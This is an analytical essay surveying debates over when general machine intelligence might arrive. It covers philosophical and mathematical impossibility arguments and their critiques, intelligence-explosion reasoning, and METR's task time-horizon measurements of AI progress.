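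They divide technological change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns a method into a product, such as a tool that helps lawyers find relevant cases. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, sometimes after changes to organisations, habits and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit. If invention took two years and the other stages took twenty, making invention instantaneous would shorten the whole process by less than a tenth.

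Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for productivity. The large gains came when factory owners rearranged whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. In medicine, a tool for predicting sepsis appeared accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which comes too late to serve as a warning. Mistakes like this make hospitals cautious. Even where little is at stake, people may use a product without relying on it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

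The stages also feed back into one another. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to gather experience safely on real roads.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, suggests how people who expect faster change might respond. Factories had to adapt to electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt itself to the workplace. Cautious firms might also lose out to bolder rivals, as taxi companies did when Uber disregarded taxi laws. Programming is a useful test because mistakes are often easy to detect. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk published as Narayanan (2026), Narayanan said that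 software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seem to be real, but much looser in some occupations than in others.

Neither author accepts the label of sceptic. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, on their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that a disappointing model should not count for their view, or a new breakthrough against it, since their forecast never depended on progress stopping. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about how people use AI can test their view.

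Narayanan and Kapoor have gradually paid more attention to recursive self-improvement, the process behind the supposed Singularity. In 2025 they said little about it, arguing that the obstacles to powerful AI lie largely outside the machine, where a better design cannot remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened. In his 2026 talk Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement, although he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In October *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan 2026) called some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising", both technically and economically. The following month Kapoor and colleagues announced STABL, a non-profit research group. They expect AI's abilities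 to keep improving quickly, and one of the group's four lines of research is measuring progress towards self-improvement.

Someone could accept all of this and still expect AGI next year. The framework supports Boden's doubts about a sudden Singularity much more than her doubts that anyone will build a human-level machine.

### Predicting a century ahead

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes about AI's future rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how technology develops. They call people who expect AGI to transform society "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is inevitable, while weak ones such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom think it is likely.

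Weak skeptics are willing to make long-range forecasts but disagree with the transformationalists about the trend. The forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, argues that growth which looks exponential usually levels off in an S-shaped curve. In 2005 he used such a curve to predict that internet use would settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has since passed 90%. Stronger skeptics believe that nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology, or that shorter-term questions should come first. Fisher and Severini put Boden in this group, with the economist Daron Acemoglu.

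The classification fits Boden's description of her position as a bet, but not her statement to a Cambridge audience that anyone expecting AGI within a century would be disappointed. That statement is a long-term technological forecast with a date, which makes her a weak skeptic by Fisher and Severini's definitions, however confident she sounded. Acemoglu was more consistent, limiting his analysis of AI's economic effects to ten years. Fisher and Severini also say the strongest skeptics are often unwilling to discuss AGI, but Boden wrote a chapter on the Singularity.

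They think transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof. They write that anyone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the pattern of history will stay much the same, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. The last requirement is too strict, because slower progress could also lead to AGI if researchers were already close. Anyone who rules out AGI for a hundred years makes assumptions about the course of technology that are at least as bold.

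### How much theory AGI needs

All these writers agree with Boden that success at a narrow task can mislead people and that more computing power alone is not enough. None of them clearly accepts her premise that AGI requires a complete theory of human psychology.

Mitchell comes closest to Boden's view. She wants a science of intelligence that covers various natural systems, not only people, partly so that researchers can tell how much progress they are making. She compares current AI to alchemy, in which people mix substances and see what happens. This comparison supports Boden's case better than the history of the steam engine does, because alchemists never made gold, and the physicists who eventually did needed a theory of the atom.

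Larson complained, as Boden did, that the field lacked a theory, but he mainly wanted an account of one kind of inference. Marcus would borrow a few principles from the study of the mind, such as built-in knowledge of objects and causes, without waiting for a complete theory of psychology. LeCun is looking for a better design and a better source of training data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect useful knowledge to come from building products and watching how they fail.

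This difference affects how long AGI might take. A complete theory of the mind could easily be a century away, but researchers might find one missing method of inference, or a better way to learn from video, within a few years. LeCun, who is strongly dismissive of today's language models, has suggested that machines could approach human-level intelligence in roughly a decade if the new methods work.

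## Arguments that machines can never reach general intelligence

Some critics of AI go further than Boden and hold that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Their older arguments are philosophical and concern the body and life, and Boden discussed these in her 2016 book. More recent arguments use mathematics to set limits on what a machine can learn from data. Boden died before the latest of these appeared, but much of her writing on computation and the brain is relevant to them.

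### Intelligence and the body

Hubert Dreyfus based his case against AI on phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that starts from how people experience the world. He drew mainly on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. According to a review of his book in The New York Review of Books, he set out to show "on general philosophical grounds" that machines could not match human ability, except perhaps at some very narrow problems.

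Most AI researchers of the 1960s assumed that intelligent behaviour consists of applying rules to facts. Dreyfus thought most human knowledge is skill. An experienced driver does not consult a rule about how far to turn the wheel. If she tried to write her skill down as rules, she would also need rules for when to apply them, then rules for applying those, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies are already skilled at dealing with their surroundings, and because their needs make some things matter to them.

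Dreyfus used the chair as an example. To know what a chair is, someone has to understand sitting, which makes sense only for creatures that get tired and whose knees bend the right way. It also helps to live among people who eat at tables. Dreyfus concluded that a machine without such a body and life would not share our understanding of chairs, however many facts about them its programmers supplied. A robot's casing would not be enough either, because in this tradition, as Boden presents it on pages 137–138 of her book, being embodied means being a living creature actively engaged with its surroundings.

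AI researchers objected early on. Papert (1968), in the MIT memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, separated the empirical parts of Dreyfus's case from those he meant to hold a priori. The distinction is useful because Dreyfus often mixed the two. In 1965 he emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to an MIT program called Mac Hack. His defeat showed the risk of using the failures of current programs to support a claim about permanent limits, though it did not refute his philosophical argument.

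Douglas Lenat, who created the common-sense system CYC, later raised the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been blind from birth and had never been able to use her hands, yet she was highly intelligent and well informed, largely because other people had read to her. Lenat took this as evidence that language can supply knowledge that the body does not. Dreyfus answered that Madeleine still had a human body, with a front and a back, feelings, and the experience of being moved through space. That is true, but it weakens his position, because if a body that can do so little is enough, very little of what she knew can have come from bodily skill.

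Large language models are a much harder case for Dreyfus. They have no bodies, but they can explain why someone with a bad back might avoid a low stool. People have written a great deal about living in a body, and the models learned from that writing. Dreyfus expected programs to fail at this sort of everyday understanding. He could fairly say that his main target was programs built from explicit rules, and that neural networks acquire something closer to skill. But in the 1992 edition of his book he argued that a network would generalise as we do only if it had needs, emotions and a body like ours. The models of 2026 have none of these, and although some of their mistakes are strange, they generalise in recognisably human ways across many subjects. His argument still has some force for physical skills, which no one can learn entirely from descriptions.

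Even if Dreyfus is right, artificial intelligence of a non-human kind might still be possible. Susser (2013), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Body*, accepts that the prospects for artificial human intelligence would then be bleak, but finds it difficult to apply Dreyfus's work to non-human intelligence because that work is so centred on human beings. This matters for AGI because a machine might do every kind of thinking that people do, but in a very different way.

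Boden thought the disagreement about bodies reflected a deeper one about whether a science of the mind is possible. On pages 145–146 she explains that AI researchers and most English-speaking philosophers assume it is. Phenomenologists deny this because they think that scientific concepts grow out of human experience and so cannot explain that experience. Boden reports that neither side has a decisive argument, since the two do not agree on what basic terms such as "reason" and "truth" mean. She worked on the scientific side all her life but did not claim to have refuted the other.

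### Mind, life and metabolism

In *Incarnation*, Wolfendale separates the phenomenologists' objection to bodiless AI from one he calls "vitalist", which holds that living matter is special. Some vitalists think a mind has to be made of meat, while others have more abstract requirements, such as organic unity.

Boden sets out an argument of this kind on pages 143–145. Only living things have minds. All living things metabolise, meaning that they take in energy and materials to build and maintain their own bodies. Computers can model metabolism but do not metabolise. Therefore, no computer can have a mind, and even an AGI that performed superbly would not really be intelligent.

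Boden regarded metabolism as a defining feature of life, and in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998) she distinguished three senses of the word. In the weakest, a thing metabolises if it needs energy to exist and act. Every running program does, so even a virtual creature on a computer could count as alive. In a stricter sense, a thing must also have its own energy supply. A robot that returns to its charger when its battery runs low might qualify, but a purely virtual creature would not. In the strictest sense, a thing must budget its energy to produce and repair its own body, through chemical exchanges complex enough to keep one another in balance. Bacteria do this, but no existing robot does. Boden held that this sense rules out life in software, however accurately a program simulates an organism's chemistry.

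Boden was less sure that a mind has to be alive. She later considered whether evolution could connect life and mind. Some philosophers think that a state of a frog's brain is about flies because states like it helped the frog's ancestors to catch them. If evolution gives thoughts their meaning, then perhaps life makes mind possible. But Boden pointed out that it is unclear whether everything alive must have evolved. Even if it must, someone would still have to show that only living things could have minds.

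The premise about modelling also holds for some processes but not others. Simulating a storm produces no rain, but simulating a calculation gives the right answer because it is a way of calculating. The argument works only if thinking is more like a storm than a calculation. Functionalists say it is more like a calculation, and the fact that computers do not metabolise cannot settle that dispute.

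Even if every premise is true, the argument sets no limit on what a machine can do, and neither do Seth's doubts about conscious machines. A mathematician, for example, can check a proof line by line without knowing whether its author was alive. Someone who accepts the argument could consistently expect a machine to match people at every intellectual task by next year, and would only have to deny that it was thinking.

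*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* tries to derive a limit on machines' abilities from a feature of living things. An organism depends on its environment, so what happens there matters to it. The paper claims that engineers would have to re-create this condition to build an autonomous, generally capable machine. If that were true, a machine to which nothing matters should fail at some tasks, and researchers could look for them. But the paper says only that re-creating the condition "may not be feasible", which is far from proof that it is impossible.

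### A future unlike the past

The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) contains an earlier version of the argument. They defended the claim at length in the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022, and answer their critics in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026).

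Some critics start from the fact that computers run algorithms, which they say implement mathematical models. They argue that if nobody can adequately model a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce what it does. They think mathematics can model only fragments of what they call complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and never settle into a fixed range of possible states. They count human beings and societies among these systems.

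Much of their formal case concerns ergodicity. Imagine many copies of the same process, all running at once. Someone could average a quantity across all the copies, or follow one copy for a very long time and average over its history. The process is ergodic with respect to that quantity if the two averages agree:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

On the left is the average of X along one history, and on the right is its average across all the copies.

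Landgrebe and Smith take an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler tosses a fair coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average growth factor is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05, so the game seems to pay 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so in the long run she loses about 5% a round.

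If a very large group of players each began with £100, their average wealth after 100 rounds would be about £13,000. A player with 50 heads and 50 tails would have 52 pence. Only about one player in seven would be ahead, and a few extremely lucky ones would hold most of the money.

Landgrebe and Smith then apply the idea to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a set of examples. The standard theory guarantees that a model with a low error on enough examples will also do well on new cases, if those cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people and their surroundings keep producing situations with a different distribution. They conclude that past data cannot adequately represent the future, so no machine trained on such data can achieve general intelligence.

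This conclusion does not follow from the gamble. The gamble is non-ergodic, but its rules never change. Anyone who recorded enough rounds could learn that the multipliers are 1.5 and 0.6, that they are equally likely, and that most players will be ruined. A process can therefore be non-ergodic without its distribution changing, and only a changing distribution undermines the guarantee. Ergodicity also does not determine whether a process is predictable. Spins of a fair roulette wheel are ergodic, but nobody can predict the next one. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead in an idealised solar system, which is non-ergodic because each planet keeps to its own orbit for ever. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably warn that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, but this means that their case depends on what they say about those systems, and the mathematics of ergodicity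 adds little support.

Distributions do change, and a model can fail when they do. A model trained in 2019 to forecast travel would have been useless in the spring of 2020. Such changes remove the guarantee of success, but they don't make failure certain. Many leave much intact, such as the laws of physics, the grammar of English and most of what people want, and a model that has learned these things can use them in new situations. It can also take in new information after training, by reading a document or searching the web.

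#### Their answers to two objections

One objection to Landgrebe and Smith's view relies on universal approximation theorems. Around 1990, researchers proved that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, then some network can reproduce it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorems show networks to be expressive enough. They reply that the theorems do not show that training will find the right weights, that they cover fixed functions on bounded ranges while the real world is open and shifting, and that they assume a stable function exists to approximate. The first two points are correct, and together they show that the theorems cannot establish that AGI is achievable.

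A more ambitious objection starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, and his proposal is now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. If he is right and the brain is a finite physical system, a computer can in principle simulate a brain.

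Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists and accept that the mind is physical, but they point out that the principle is a conjecture. They also say that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They believe nobody will ever obtain these. Even a perfect simulation, they argue, would follow only one possible history of the brain and would not predict an open environment.

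The last reply sets too high a standard for the simulation, which only has to match a person. A person also lives through only one history and cannot predict an open environment, but is still intelligent. A perfect simulation of that person, connected to suitable senses and limbs, would presumably cope no worse. The reply about particles is a strong objection to an exact copy, but a brain's intelligence probably does not depend on the position of every particle. The particles move constantly, and people can still think when they have a fever or have drunk coffee.

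Their answer also changes their claim. Landgrebe and Smith describe their thesis as "modal and universal", meaning that AGI could not exist at any time. Yet they write that their view is compatible with simulating a brain being possible in principle, because they assert that nobody can obtain the necessary models in practice. This position is closer to Boden's than the word "impossible" suggests. She too thought that researchers lacked most of the knowledge needed to copy a brain, but she treated this as a reason to expect a very long wait.

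#### Whether the argument proves too much

People also have to learn from a finite past. A child has a few years of experience and whatever evolution has built into the brain, and evolution too worked only with past environments. Yet people are not helpless in new situations, so a finite past can prepare a system for an open future.

Landgrebe and Smith write that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. On their account, then, at least one physical system copes with an unpredictable world without an adequate mathematical model of it. The lack of such a model therefore cannot by itself explain why a machine must fail.

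Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a brain does not run a model, whereas a computer can only run models. They would then have to show that only something like a brain can cope with novelty, which does not follow from the world being non-ergodic. A program does not need a model of the whole world to learn general methods, such as looking for a cause, trying something and checking the result. They also say that nobody could ever collect training data for practical skills that people use unconsciously. Robots can generate such data by acting and recording what happens, although they still have a long way to go.

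Landgrebe and Smith's essay includes one prediction that people can test now, which is that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. As worded, the prediction is already false, because nearly every long conversation with a language model contains such sequences, as does a proof of a previously unproved conjecture. They might reply that mathematics is a poor test because its rules do not change, and that machines will fail where the rules do change. That prediction is more plausible, but it concerns how well machines adapt, which researchers have to find out by experiment. Landgrebe and Smith also criticise the benchmarks that people use as evidence of general ability, although they accept that faulty benchmarks would not prove their own thesis.

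### A theorem about learning from people

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues are willing to assume, as Boden did, that thinking is a form of computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), they say they have proved that making human-like minds is nevertheless computationally intractable.

A problem is intractable when the resources needed to solve it grow faster than any fixed power of its size. For a problem of size *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000 of them, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs more than 10³⁰, which would take any existing computer far longer than a human lifetime. An intractable problem may be solvable in principle, and small cases may be easy, but no method solves all cases efficiently as they grow.

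#### What the theorem covers

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia who wants to build a human-like AI from records of human behaviour. Each record pairs a situation *s* with something a person did in it. Ingenia can collect as many records as she has time for, and they contain no errors. She may use any method of machine learning, including methods not yet invented. The program she can store has a maximum length, *K*, and she is guaranteed that a suitable program exists.

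The program, A, has to choose a behaviour for each situation. Out of all the possible behaviours B, some set Bₛ contains the ones that a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia succeeds if

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

where *n* is the length of the description of a situation. The fraction is the score that random guessing would achieve. If people might do 5 of 100 possible things, for example, it is 5%. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it does not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/*n*. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time either, but only with a probability that meets the same condition. The standard is deliberately very low, and according to the theorem no tractable method can reach it.

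The proof compares Ingenia's task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which the input is a set of samples, each a string of *n* bits with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the task is to decide which. Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that, even with such a wide gap between the two possibilities, this is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

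Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Someone could give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the resulting program on fresh samples. If, after enough repetitions, the best program did noticeably better than chance, a good short program must exist. If not, there is almost certainly none. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if no fast method can do that, hers cannot exist.

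#### The assumption behind it

The last step assumes that no fast method, even one that makes random choices, can solve every problem in NP. Hirahara's theorem needs this assumption because its proof uses randomised reductions, which use random choices to translate one problem into another. The assumption is slightly stronger than the better-known one that P does not equal NP, which concerns only methods that make no random choices. Most computer scientists believe both, but neither has been proved.

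The theorem does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in NP, takes exponential time. Refuting that hypothesis would therefore not by itself undermine the reasoning of van Rooij and colleagues. Without the hypothesis, however, the theorem gives no particular rate at which the resources needed for learning must grow. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up to human-level situations would take an "astronomical" amount of resources, but "intractable" means only that the resources needed eventually outgrow every fixed power of *n*, which could happen quite slowly.

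#### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is about the wrong data. He points out that they use the same symbol for two different things. When they describe Ingenia's task, it stands for the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it stands for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn from every such distribution. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some simple functions are hard to learn from examples, but this does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

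To show that the argument must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaced "AGI" in it with recognizing images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those images, which neural networks have done well since 2012. It would even prove that a machine cannot learn to tell whether an image is brighter or darker than a medium grey.

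Real data is easier to learn from because it has structure. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form shapes, which form objects. A learning method can use this structure if it has suitable inductive biases, or built-in tendencies to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors to every part of a picture, which suits photographs well. Nobody has proved or disproved that a suitable bias exists for human behaviour in general.

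The objection also undermines van Rooij and colleagues' argument that if Ingenia fails even with perfect data, real engineers with messy data must do worse. As Guerzhoy observes, the proof requires her method to work on data that has nothing to do with people, which is a harder task than any real engineer has.

In Hirahara's hard cases where a short program works, the label depends only on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits such data, but hard to decide whether a short program can express it. An engineer with room for a somewhat longer program could therefore quickly learn to predict the labels. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to buy more memory, and they say that anyone who promises AGI must assume their method keeps working as the limit rises. But they give no reason to think that human behaviour resembles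 Hirahara's cases, where the whole difficulty comes from a tight limit on program length.

#### Possible repairs

Of the points Guerzhoy discusses, the closest to a defence of the theorem is the suggestion that human behaviour is almost arbitrary. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is much too weak, since it still allows strings of gibberish that no person would produce. He thinks a proof that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary would be very interesting, but the paper does not contain one.

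Another possible repair uses the fact that people can follow algorithms. Someone could encrypt a message with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the result without the key, so perhaps some human behaviour is impossible to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps, those steps could go into the training data and make the task easier. Failing to guess the output of a secret code would also hardly count against a machine's intelligence, because people cannot guess it either.

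Like the argument from ergodicity, the theorem would prove too much if it applied to human data, because it would imply that children can't learn to behave like other people. Children do learn this, within a few years and from a limited number of examples. Van Rooij and colleagues could say that evolution gives children a head start. But this head start is an inductive bias, and if such biases make the problem manageable for children, van Rooij and colleagues need a reason why no machine could have biases that do the same.

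Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that a physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened or computer scientists are wrong to think that P ≠ NP. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. A third option is to reject the claim that the task is intractable. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues concerns learning from recorded human behaviour, which evolution did not do, so evolution is not a direct counterexample to it. Evolution counts only against their broader conclusion that remaking human-like minds is infeasible.

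Van Rooij and colleagues also conclude that existing systems "fail to capture the distribution of human behaviour even approximately". The theorem cannot support this even if it does apply to human data. It describes how the resources needed for learning grow as situations become more complex, but does not establish at what size they become too great. Language models also seem to meet the standard of doing slightly better than chance easily, at least in writing. Most of their replies to questions are sensible, while almost no random string of letters would be. Van Rooij and colleagues respond to such apparent successes by saying that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests do find differences between models and people, but this response would prevent any success from counting against their view.

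Van Rooij and colleagues quote Boden's history of cognitive science and want AI to be a tool for studying the mind again, as it was for her. If their theorem applied to people, it would have given her the decisive argument that she admitted sceptics lacked.

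## The case for rapid progress

No one has yet proved that general machine intelligence is impossible, so the dispute is about how quickly anyone can build it. People who expect it soon argue that AI is improving fast and has begun to speed up its own development. They also argue that a machine can learn from data what Boden thought its makers would have to understand first.

### The intelligence explosion

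The British mathematician I. J. Good published the original argument about self-improvement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he concluded that such a machine could "design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in Luuk, 2026, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*). Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

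Good's argument does not establish how large each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 points on some scale of ability, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but the total gain stays below 20 points. An intelligence explosion requires the gains to stay large and to come quickly, and Good gave little reason to expect either.

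Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, added human competition to the argument. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in the paper he wrote for NASA in 1993: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion like Good's, and the desire for competitive advantage. Vinge expected people to stop at nothing to build superintelligent machines first, because the machines would be so valuable. This part of his argument has held up well. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for AI companies to slow down together. Anthropic has continued to release stronger models in the meantime.

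Ray Kurzweil tried to explain why progress would not level off. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then rapidly, then reaching a plateau. But he thinks a new technology takes over as the old one slows, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that each new curve is steeper than the last, so the whole series looks like one long exponential. This answers Theodore Modis's point that exponential growth usually flattens, but only if there is always a new technology to take over. In air travel there was none, and airliners today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Fisher and Severini also describe a forerunner of Kurzweil's, the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling. Adams extended the pattern to human thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

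### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). By "AI" he means a machine at least as intelligent as a human, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
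3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that no war, ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

Chalmers supports the first premise partly by appealing to evolution. A blind process produced human intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. For the second premise, he relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Having children produces intelligence but is not extendible, because parents can't get a more intelligent child by doing more of the same. Training a neural network seems extendible, since engineers can use more data or a larger network.

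The third premise depends on a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its makers can design another that is 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the 25th machine will be nearly 11 times as intelligent as the original makers, because 1.1²⁵ ≈ 10.8.

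Boden could have accepted most of Chalmers's argument. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades, so his conclusion is compatible with her view that AGI would not arrive within a hundred years. Someone who expects AGI in the next few years needs evidence about the speed of progress, which Chalmers does not try to provide.

### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth assumptions behind the Singularity lack support. Chalmers had defended proportionality by arguing that Turing was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person on most measures, but vastly better at designing intelligent machines. Thorstad replies that a comparison between two people is weak evidence about machines many times more intelligent than either.

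He also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Progress can also stall at whichever step is slowest, and physical limits will eventually constrain hardware. Exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

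People who expect an explosion have a good reply about ideas. Companies have to recruit human researchers, but they can copy an AI researcher, so better AI also increases the supply of research. Let *R* be the total amount of research done so far and *S* the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that

S ∝ Rʳ

Doubling the total research makes the software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is ½. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. If *r* is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. If *r* is above 1, each takes less time, until something else limits progress. So progress can accelerate even as ideas become harder to find. Thorstad is right that nobody has established which case applies, because published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

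His point about linear gains is weaker. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Whether progress looks linear or explosive depends on the scale, so an exponential chart doesn't prove an explosion either.

Thorstad argues against the Singularity, not AGI. AGI could arrive soon without an intelligence explosion if ordinary research is moving fast enough, and researchers can check how fast it is moving.

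### The length of tasks AI can complete

The best-known measure of this speed comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how researchers calculate it. They assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark automatically. One of them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, is to speed up a program for testing financial trades, which takes a human programmer about eight hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model on each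 task six times and then fits a curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and *k* controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *k* = 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task, and it reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of half an hour or less.

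In 2019 the language model GPT-2 could manage tasks that take a person about two seconds. By August 2025 GPT-5 could manage tasks that take a person over two hours. METR (2026) calculated in January that the length of task models could manage had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 131 days since 2023. At the faster rate, it grows almost sevenfold in a year.

Progress in 2026 was faster than Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected. In January she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, compared with five for a model released ten weeks earlier. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough to challenge the model. By May, Claude Mythos Preview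 could do tasks of at least 16 hours, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything higher. In November METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

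The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A consistent error in those human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. But because horizons double about every four months, an error of that size would shift the date at which AI reached any given horizon by only about five months.

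Equal steps on the time-horizon scale may also not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may have come from this easier range, but the growth in 2026 did not, because by then all the horizons were far beyond 30 minutes.

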